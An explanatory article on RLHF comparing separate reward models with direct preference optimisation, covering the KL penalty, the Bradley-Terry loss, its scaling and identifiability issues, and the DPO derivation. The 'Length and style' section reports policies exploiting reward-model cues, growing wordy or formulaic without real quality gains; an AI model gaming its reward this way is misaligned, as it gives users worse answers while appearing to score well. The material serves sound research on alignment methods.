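# Trade-offs between separate reward models and direct preference optimisation in RLHF

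## Two ways to train a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Usually, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. These comparisons are easier to collect than demonstrations. Writing an ideal answer takes time and skill, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is often no single correct answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

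There are two ways to train a language model on such comparisons. The classical method first trains a second network, the reward model, to score any answer, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons in a single supervised stage, without a second network. Both methods can start from the same data, and in theory they have the same objective. In practice they can produce different models, and researchers have argued about why since 2023.

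### The basic terms

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A language model is a policy, written π, where the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action. For each prompt x, it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y. Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref.

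A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers, one chosen and one rejected. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator chose GPT-4's answer. The pair records only which answer was chosen, not how much better it was or whether the annotator liked the correct name, the full sentence or the caution.

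The *reward* is a number that scores an answer to a prompt, with higher numbers for better answers. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the comparisons. An *explicit reward model* is a separate network that outputs this number, usually a language model with its last layer replaced by a linear head. A policy also defines an *implicit reward*, β log(π/π_ref), which is positive if training has made an answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

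The *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, writes it as an average. One draws answers from the trained policy, divides each answer's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference, takes the logarithm and averages the results. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that only the two answers about South Africa exist and that the reference policy gives each of them half the time. Training then raises the Ramaphosa answer to 90%:

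KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

Reaching the same 90% probability moves the policy much further from the reference policy if the reference policy rarely gave that answer. Starting from 1%, the divergence is about 3.8 nats.

The constant β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference. Let the Ramaphosa answer have a reward of 1 and the Zuma answer a reward of 0. Moving from 50% to 90% raises the average reward by 0.4. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.37, which leaves a net gain of only 0.03, and going on to 99% would produce a net loss (a gain of 0.49 against a penalty of 0.64). At β = 0.1 the penalty for 99% is only 0.06, so the further move increases the net reward. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference and the less the reward influences it. Real answers contain many tokens, and the divergence adds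 up across them. In one experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues set target divergences of between 3 and 12 nats for the classical method.

Training is *online* when the current policy keeps generating new answers, and scores or labels for those answers feed the next update. It is *offline* when the set of answers is fixed before training begins. Older papers sometimes use these terms differently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes its own setting as offline, meaning that labellers compared summaries in large batches. The policy still generated new summaries throughout reinforcement learning, so its training was online by the definition used here.

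### The classical pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known form of the pipeline, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The resulting model is both the starting point for the later stages and the reference policy.

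To train the reward model, the researchers then had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so this method produces many comparisons with little labelling effort. The researchers removed the last layer of a fine-tuned model and trained the rest to output a single score for each answer. The loss was based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers one answer over another depends on the difference between their scores. Even for their policy of 175 billion parameters, they used a reward model of 6 billion, both to save computation and because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

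Reinforcement learning is the last step, and it needs prompts but no further human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference policy. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy so that answers with a high net score become likelier, while limiting how far any one update can move it. PPO also needs a value network, which estimates the reward to expect and so steadies the updates. Over many rounds the procedure approximately maximises

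E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over the prompts and the policy's own answers.

The reward model replaces the labellers in this loop and can score as many answers as the policy generates. But it was trained on only a limited sample of comparisons, so Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy's answers close to the kind in that sample. They also use it to keep the answers varied, since without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. Developers can also have labellers compare answers from the improved policy, fit a new reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons still came from the supervised models.

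### The single step of DPO

DPO keeps the supervised fine-tuning and the preference pairs and replaces the rest. For each pair, the training code computes how much more likely the chosen answer is under the language model than under the reference policy, does the same for the rejected answer, and adjusts the language model to widen the gap between the two. This applies the reward model's loss to the policy's implicit reward. Pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

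Direct preference optimisation uses no reward network or value network, and it doesn't generate answers during training. It still uses the reference policy, because the implicit reward depends on it, and it keeps β as a setting in the loss.

Ideally, the answers in each pair come from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues describe the method that way, but they expected most users to take a public dataset whose answers came from another model. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the model that produced the answers.

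The two routes also differ in the prompts they can use. PPO can train on prompts for which nobody has compared answers, because the reward model scores whatever the policy generates, whereas plain DPO needs compared answers for every prompt. To test whether this puts DPO at a disadvantage, Rafailov and colleagues took policies trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to human-written ones in 36% of cases and the PPO policy's in 26%, although PPO had trained on additional unlabelled prompts. The test covered only one pair of datasets, and the researchers called the result initial evidence.

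### A short history

The reward model began as a way to save human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, but the agents needed far more hours of experience than a person could watch. They asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds, fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agents against it. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used the same approach to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to general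 instructions in 2022, and their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. On the Reddit task, with GPT-4 as judge and models of at most 6 billion parameters, they measured a win rate of about 61% against the human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO.

Open-model developers adopted DPO quickly. Lambert lists Zephyr-β in October 2023, then Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B, among the models trained with DPO or a variant. His examples of preference data for such methods include Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 in 2025. He recommends that most practitioners start with DPO because it is simple and its results are strong relative to those of reinforcement learning.

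### Two choices that look like one

People comparing PPO with DPO tend to conflate the decision to use a separate reward model with the decision to run online reinforcement learning. Standard PPO does both and plain DPO does neither, so comparing the two cannot show which decision caused a difference in results.

The team behind Starling, an open model from late 2023, reported that online reinforcement learning against a reward model improved their model, while a preliminary run of DPO brought no significant gain. Lambert quotes their account in *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a December 2023 post in the newsletter Interconnects. They suggested that offline methods may be weaker than online ones with a good reward model. They also suggested that their starting model had already been through another form of offline preference training, which may have left DPO little to add. Their experiment could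 not separate these explanations.

Other projects have used a reward model without reinforcement learning, or trained online without building a reward model. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) generated up to 128 answers per instruction with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ranked a selection of them with an existing open-source reward model, and then ran ordinary DPO on the resulting pairs. It used a reward model because human labels are expensive and hard to reproduce. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the online AI feedback method of Guo and colleagues, which needs no trained reward model. At each training step, the current policy produces two answers, a general-purpose language model is prompted to pick the better one, and a DPO update follows.

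| | Online: the current policy supplies new answers | Offline: the answers are fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate reward model** | PPO against a 6-billion-parameter reward model, as in Ouyang and colleagues | A reward model labels a stock of answers and DPO trains on the pairs, as in *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* |
| **No separate reward model** | A prompted language model picks between two new answers, the online AI feedback described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* | DPO on existing human comparisons, as in Rafailov and colleagues |

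The columns are labelled "online" rather than "online reinforcement learning" because online training does not require a reinforcement learning algorithm. The experiments in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) ran DPO in rounds. An 8-billion-parameter model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the answer with the highest reward-model score became the chosen one. The updated model then generated the answers for the next round. Reinforcement learning also does not require a learned reward model. For code, the reward can come from running the program.

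Developers can also choose how to label the new answers. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) lists methods that use the policy itself as judge and methods that train a discriminator during the process. The paper itself uses an off-the-shelf ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark for following instructions, online DPO did about as well with a discriminator that the experimenters trained themselves as with the small ranking model.

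There is evidence that the choice between online and offline training matters in its own right. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that online methods clearly outperformed offline ones, and that neither the quality of the offline data nor its coverage of possible answers convincingly explained the gap. The gap also persisted across different types of loss function. Offline training produced policies that were better at telling the chosen answer from the rejected one but worse at generating good answers. So when PPO beats DPO, part of the advantage may come from training on fresh answers rather than from using a separate reward model.

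What a separate reward model adds is a narrower question than whether PPO or DPO works better. A second network would be hard to justify if it ranked every answer exactly as the policy's implicit reward does, so it matters when the two agree. In his 2023 post, Lambert listed as an open question whether the implicit reward behaves like a standard reward model's score. Where the two differ, the extra model is useful only if it ranks unseen answers better or provides labels for new ones. Its score is also based on a finite set of comparisons, so it is unclear how far to trust it once the policy gives answers unlike those the labellers read.

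## The Bradley-Terry loss and what a scalar reward model learns

Nearly all reward models in RLHF turn labellers' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use a version of the same formula. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

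P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the assumptions about labellers behind this formula. They assume that each answer has one true utility, the same for everybody, and that each labeller misjudges each answer by some personal amount and picks whichever then looks better. They also assume that the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. The probability that a labeller picks the answer with the higher true utility is then exactly the sigmoid of the gap between the two utilities. If the errors are normal instead, the result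 is the older Thurstone model, which has a very similar curve.

### From choices to a loss

The loss follows by maximum likelihood, which means picking the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Training therefore minimises the average over pairs of

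loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the Ramaphosa answer is σ(1) = 0.731. If the labeller chooses that answer, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeller chooses the Zuma answer, the gap is −1, the probability 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the gap between them unchanged, so neither loss changes.

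### The network

Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models, can estimate a separate rating for each model, as a chess federation does for each player, because it has many comparisons per model. Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a preference dataset, labellers usually compare each answer only once, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Separate scores for each answer would be too imprecise to be useful, and they wouldn't cover new answers. A reward model therefore has to compute the score from the text.

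It starts as a language model. Each token passes through the network's layers and ends up as a hidden state, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B). A language model's final layer, the unembedding layer, converts a hidden state into a value for every token that could come next. This is the layer that the linear head replaces, with a single output instead of one per token, as Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, describe. The score is

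r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where h is the hidden state at the last token, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The last token is the natural choice because each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one can reflect the whole answer.

The constant b cancels in the subtraction. Liu and colleagues show that, with h held fixed, fitting w is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' hidden states. In practice, developers usually train the entire network, so the features change along with their weights.

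Sun and colleagues proved that, for a neural network on top of fixed features and under smoothness conditions on the true reward, the estimated gaps between scores converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate. Their error bound is loosest for answers that differ greatly in quality. Labellers choose the higher-scoring answer 99.75% of the time when the gap is 6 and 99.97% of the time when it is 8, so telling the two gaps apart would take thousands of labels. Comparisons between answers of similar quality are more informative about the size of the gap.

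### How a pair changes the model

Write d for the gap r(chosen) − r(rejected). The loss is then log(1 + e^(−d)), and its derivative with respect to d is

−e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d) − 1

The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap d is always negative, so a gradient descent step on any pair increases the gap. The derivative's magnitude is 1 − σ(d), the probability the model assigned to the rejected response being the preferred one.

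| Gap d | Predicted probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When the model ranks a pair correctly with a reward gap of 5, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap is about 150 times smaller than when it ranks a pair wrongly by the same amount. Training therefore focuses on the pairs the model still gets wrong, some of which will be mislabelled.

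By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights w is (σ(d) − 1) × (h(chosen) − h(rejected)). A training step therefore increases the weights on features the chosen answer has more of, and the step grows with the distance between the two hidden states. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on distance distorts learning. For example, a correctly ranked pair with d = 3, a push of 0.047 and hidden states 20 units apart changes w by 0.95 times the learning rate. A pair that the model cannot rank at all, with a push of 0.5 and hidden states 1 unit apart, changes w by only 0.5 times the learning rate.

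Reasoning tasks often produce pairs of answers that differ only slightly, since one wrong line can separate a correct program from a broken one. On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and produced the weakest updates. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, updates still grew with the distance between hidden states. They corrected for this by dividing each pair's loss by that distance, relative to a running average. With base models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5%. The Bradley-Terry loss is a sound estimator in theory, but with a real network and limited training it gives more weight to pairs that the network already represents as clearly different.

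### What the score leaves open

Adding 5 to both scores made no difference in the example above, and neither does adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) have the same gaps between answers to the same prompt, so they have the same loss on any dataset of same-prompt comparisons. One reward model could score all answers about South African politics near 0 and another could score them near 100, and their losses on these comparisons would be equal as long as the gaps between answers were the same.

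Adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward is harmless for many purposes. Best-of-n sampling picks the same answer whatever c(x) is. In PPO's objective, c(x) shifts the average reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The derivation of DPO relies on the freedom to choose c(x).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so scores from different prompts or different reward models are not directly comparable. If a poem scores 3 and a proof written for another prompt scores 1, the loss gives no reason to think the poem is the better answer. Ensembles have a similar problem. Suppose one reward model scores a pair of responses at 1.2 and 0.2, and another scores the same pair at 6.2 and 5.2. Both imply the same preference with the same strength, but a cautious developer who takes the lower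 of the two models' scores for each response will always be using the first model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², which pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a similar centring term, which stops the scores of ensemble members from drifting apart for reasons unrelated to real uncertainty.

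Released reward models nevertheless compare answers across prompts better than the loss requires. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, each with a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. A random selection would have averaged 2.83. The selections made with six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged 3.20 to 3.33. They then subtracted from each answer's score the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking intact, but the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest falls were for models trained only on pairs, with a loss that does not depend on how scores compare across prompts. A plausible explanation for the models' accuracy across prompts is that they score every prompt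 with the same weights, so features that mark a good answer to one prompt also raise the scores of good answers to others.

This fortunate by-product has limits. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a score threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of their data. On a related dataset, the same threshold kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six models. They also trained small models with a loss that fits each prompt's average human rating as well as the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the answers these models selected were rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer who wants to compare scores across prompts therefore has reason to collect ratings as well as comparisons.

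Preference data can leave more than an additive constant in the reward undetermined. If labellers compare answer A with B and answer C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, their choices do not determine whether A is better than C. This is one way the Bradley-Terry model can lack a unique maximum likelihood estimate, a possibility that *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* describes as well known. The network's ranking of A and C then depends on how it generalises, and networks generalise differently. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries and of assistant answers was below one percentage point. Yet when scoring 16 answers, two models from different pretraining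 runs gave the top score to different answers more than half the time.

### Why scores can grow without limit

The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the scores, provided that labellers sometimes disagree. If 73.1% of them prefer one answer, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, and doubling that gap would raise the predicted share to 88%. But most pairs have only one label, which is equivalent to unanimous agreement when fitting the model.

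Suppose the network ranks every training pair correctly, so the data are *separable*. Doubling the weights w doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair. The loss is 0.313 for a gap of 1, 0.127 for a gap of 2, 0.007 for a gap of 5 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further, and no finite set of weights minimises it.

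The gap d between the two scores grows more slowly as it widens. Once d is large, the gradient with respect to d has a magnitude close to e^(−d), so at a constant learning rate each further unit of gap takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Training usually ends long before the scores become extreme.

Contradictory labels stop the growth altogether, because larger weights then increase the loss on the misranked pairs faster than they reduce it on the others. Real data often contain many such labels. When Lochab and Zhang checked a trained reward model against its own training data, its ranking contradicted the label on about 25% of the pairs.

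Developers can also deliberately limit the gap between scores. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes the best solution finite. *ActiveUltraFeedback* describes a penalty that keeps the weights of each scoring head close to their random starting values, which has much the same effect. Label smoothing treats each label as, for example, 90% certain. The derivative then becomes σ(d) − 0.9, which is zero at a gap of 2.2, and training on the pair narrows any larger gap. Centring the scores around zero does not limit the gap by itself, since scores of 50 and −50 also add up to zero. Another common variant of the loss subtracts a margin from the gap when labellers say that one answer is much better. This adds information about the strength of the preference but pushes gaps up further.

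The scale of the scores matters once someone trains a policy against them. PPO weighs the reward against β times the KL divergence, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore produce policies at quite different distances from the reference policy because one reward model trained for longer. Developers can rescale the scores or retune β, but only if they notice the difference. DPO shares this loss, and Azar and colleagues, whom Sun and colleagues cite, warned that it can overfit badly when the sampled preferences are deterministic.

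### Preferences that a single score cannot represent

So far the assumption of one true utility has gone unchallenged. Three labellers are enough to break it. Let each of them rank answers A, B and C:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose three labellers each rank answers A, B and C consistently, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. No three scores can do this, because the three differences must add up to zero. The loss is lowest when all three answers get the same score, which predicts 50% for every comparison and gives an average loss of 0.693. A model that could predict two thirds for each pair would reach 0.637. Zhang (2025), in *Beyond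 Bradley-Terry Models*, describes any Bradley-Terry reward model as no better than a random guess on cyclic preferences.

Zhang's alternative is a general preference model, which can represent cycles. It beat a Bradley-Terry reward model on RewardBench by up to 9.1%. But RewardBench tests pairs in which one answer is clearly better, so the gain does not show how often cycles occur in real preference data. If cycles are rare, or confined to answers of nearly equal quality, giving the answers in a cycle equal scores is a tolerable approximation.

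Disagreement between labellers is probably a more common problem, and it does not require a cycle in their preferences. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, and each labeller chooses the kind they prefer 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 3. In the pooled data, the short answer wins 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of comparisons, so the reward model fits a gap of ln(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36. The result would be the same if every labeller chose the short answer 59% of the time. The fitted probability is correct for a labeller drawn at random, but it does not describe any individual labeller, and a policy that always gives the higher-scoring answer will disappoint 40% of them.

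Pooling labellers' comparisons can even reverse the ranking that averaging their utilities would give. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A by a gap of 2 and 40% prefer B by a gap of 5. B has the higher average utility, since 0.4 × 5 is more than 0.6 × 2. But labellers with a gap of 2 already choose their preferred response 88% of the time, and those with a gap of 5 do so only slightly more often, at 99%. A therefore wins 53% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher score. Whether stronger preferences should count for more is a question of values, but training with the Bradley-Terry loss favours the more frequent choice, usually without anyone having decided that it should. More labels of the same kind would not help. Developers would need to know which labeller made each choice and fit separate scores, or a score that depends on the user.

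### Length and style

The third hard case is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the longer answer is chosen in 70% of pairs. A reward model that uses only which answer is longer can score that answer ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher and reduce the average loss from 0.693 to 0.611. Length is easier to detect than factual accuracy, so a network may well learn to use length first. The distance effect that Xie and colleagues measured could make this worse, because answers in very different styles tend to have hidden states that are far apart.

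*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes this happening with a reward model trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a widely used public dataset. The model learned surface cues that predicted the chosen answer in the data, which reduces the loss. Sometimes these cues also reflect what people want, since they may like a clear layout, and a longer answer may contain more of what they asked for.

The reward becomes misleading when the policy learns to produce the cue without the quality that used to accompany it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarisation models became too wordy when trained on a reward for summary quality and too brief when trained on one for factual accuracy. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. Ensembles of reward models reduced these errors but did not remove them, because all the members had learned similar cues from the same comparisons.

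### Is the correct order enough?

Sun and colleagues respond to much of this by arguing that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly for a developer to pick the best one. It can do this without accurate preference probabilities or meaningful gaps between rewards. For example, any increasing transformation of the true reward, such as its cube, would select the same answer from a batch. They call correct ranking *order consistency* and argue that the Bradley-Terry loss is only one of several ways to achieve it.

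Their simpler alternative is to train an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single answer, whether it was the chosen or the rejected one in its pair, and to use the classifier's log-odds as the score. The conference version of their paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, reports more than 12,000 training runs with six base models and two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. Existing reward models replaced human labellers, with simulated error rates between 5% and 38%. The trained models were compared using best-of-500 sampling. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

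Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar. Such comparisons would also supply the information about c(x) that same-prompt pairs lack. But the result may not carry over to human labels, because a simulated labeller can always compare two numbers, while a person asked whether a good recipe is better than a good translation may have no stable opinion.

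If only the order of the scores counts, the score no longer measures how much better one answer is than another, and σ of the gap is no longer a reliable probability. That is acceptable for best-of-n, the only use these experiments tested, but PPO maximises the average score, which depends on the gaps. If three answers score 0, 1 and 2, a policy that always gives the middle answer and one that alternates between the worst and the best both average 1. If the top score is 10 instead, the order is the same but the second policy averages 5. Reinforcement learning would then strongly favour the second policy, even though half its answers are the worst available.

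The argument also requires that a correct order exists. The three labellers with cyclic majorities have no such order, and the divided population has two. The order must also be right among the answers the policy will produce, most of which no labeller has compared.

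## How direct preference optimisation removes the reward model

Direct preference optimisation has the same objective as PPO, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For any reward function, a short formula gives the policy that maximises this objective. Rafailov and colleagues inverted the formula so that a policy determines a reward, then trained the policy by fitting that reward to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The fitted policy is already optimal for the reward it defines, so no reinforcement learning step is needed.

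### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the reward r(y) of every possible answer is available. The objective is the average, over answers y from the policy, of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β). The quantity to average becomes

−β log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is the answer's reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products are positive but generally don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Let Z be their sum over all possible answers. Dividing each product by Z gives a proper distribution:

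π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The denominator above is therefore Z times π*(y), and the whole objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reward and the reference policy but not on the policy being trained, so training can only affect the second term. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, and its net reward is β log Z.

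Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work. The result is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. PPO approaches π* by trial and error, without computing Z.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and β = 1.

| Answer | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
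|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing its entries by Z gives π*. This policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a divergence of 0.323 nats, for a net reward of 1.027, which is log Z. Keeping the reference policy would give a net reward of 0.7, with no penalty. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of ln(1/0.2) = 1.609, for a net reward of 0.391.

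With β = 5 the probabilities would be 0.429, 0.315 and 0.256, so the worst answer would still be the most likely. With β = 0.5, C would have a probability of 0.801.

B became slightly less likely even though its reward is positive, because an answer gains probability only if its reward is greater than β log Z, which is 1.027 here. The last column of the table shows the policy's implicit reward, which is the true reward minus 1.027. Subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the differences unchanged, so B still leads A by 1 and C leads B by 1. Someone with only the two policies could therefore work out the differences between rewards, but not the rewards themselves.

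### From the policy back to the reward

The same holds for any reward function. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it is one of the shifts c(x) that have no effect on the Bradley-Terry loss. It cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's:

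P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)))

In the example, labellers prefer C to A with probability σ(2) = 0.881, whether one uses the rewards or the two policies to calculate it.

Nobody has π* when training starts. DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and adjusts it until the formula predicts the labellers' choices as well as possible. For one preference pair, the loss is

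loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen | x)/π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x)/π_ref(rejected | x)))

Computing the loss for a pair takes only four numbers, the probabilities of the two answers under π and π_ref. At the start π equals π_ref, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693. Suppose a labeller chose C over A, and training has moved the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. C's log-ratio is then ln 1.5 = 0.405 and A's is ln 0.8 = −0.223. The gap is 0.629, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.652 and the loss is 0.427.

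Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, a policy that can represent any distribution can express any preferences that an unrestricted Bradley-Terry reward model can. This is because, among reward functions that differ only by a shift c(x), exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref). It is the one with Z = 1, shown in the last column of the example table.

The quantity β log Z also matters in PPO. Subtracting it from the reward does not change the best policy, but without a baseline of this kind the updates can be very noisy. PPO's value network estimates a baseline, and some earlier projects used the score of a human-written answer instead. DPO's implicit reward already has β log Z subtracted. The term also cancels in rankings of more than two answers, like those from InstructGPT's labellers, because all the answers in a ranking share a prompt.

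### When both routes reach the same policy

The derivation shows that DPO and a reward model followed by reinforcement learning both reach the best policy under four conditions:

- The labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The reward model can represent the true reward, and the language model can represent the best policy for it.
- There are enough preference pairs, and they cover the answers a trained policy might give.
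- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.

The two routes can reach the same policy under weaker conditions, but that policy may then be wrong. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about this.

Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. A policy's implicit reward is then log π(y). The theorem shows that fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, if optimisation is exact and the reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions.

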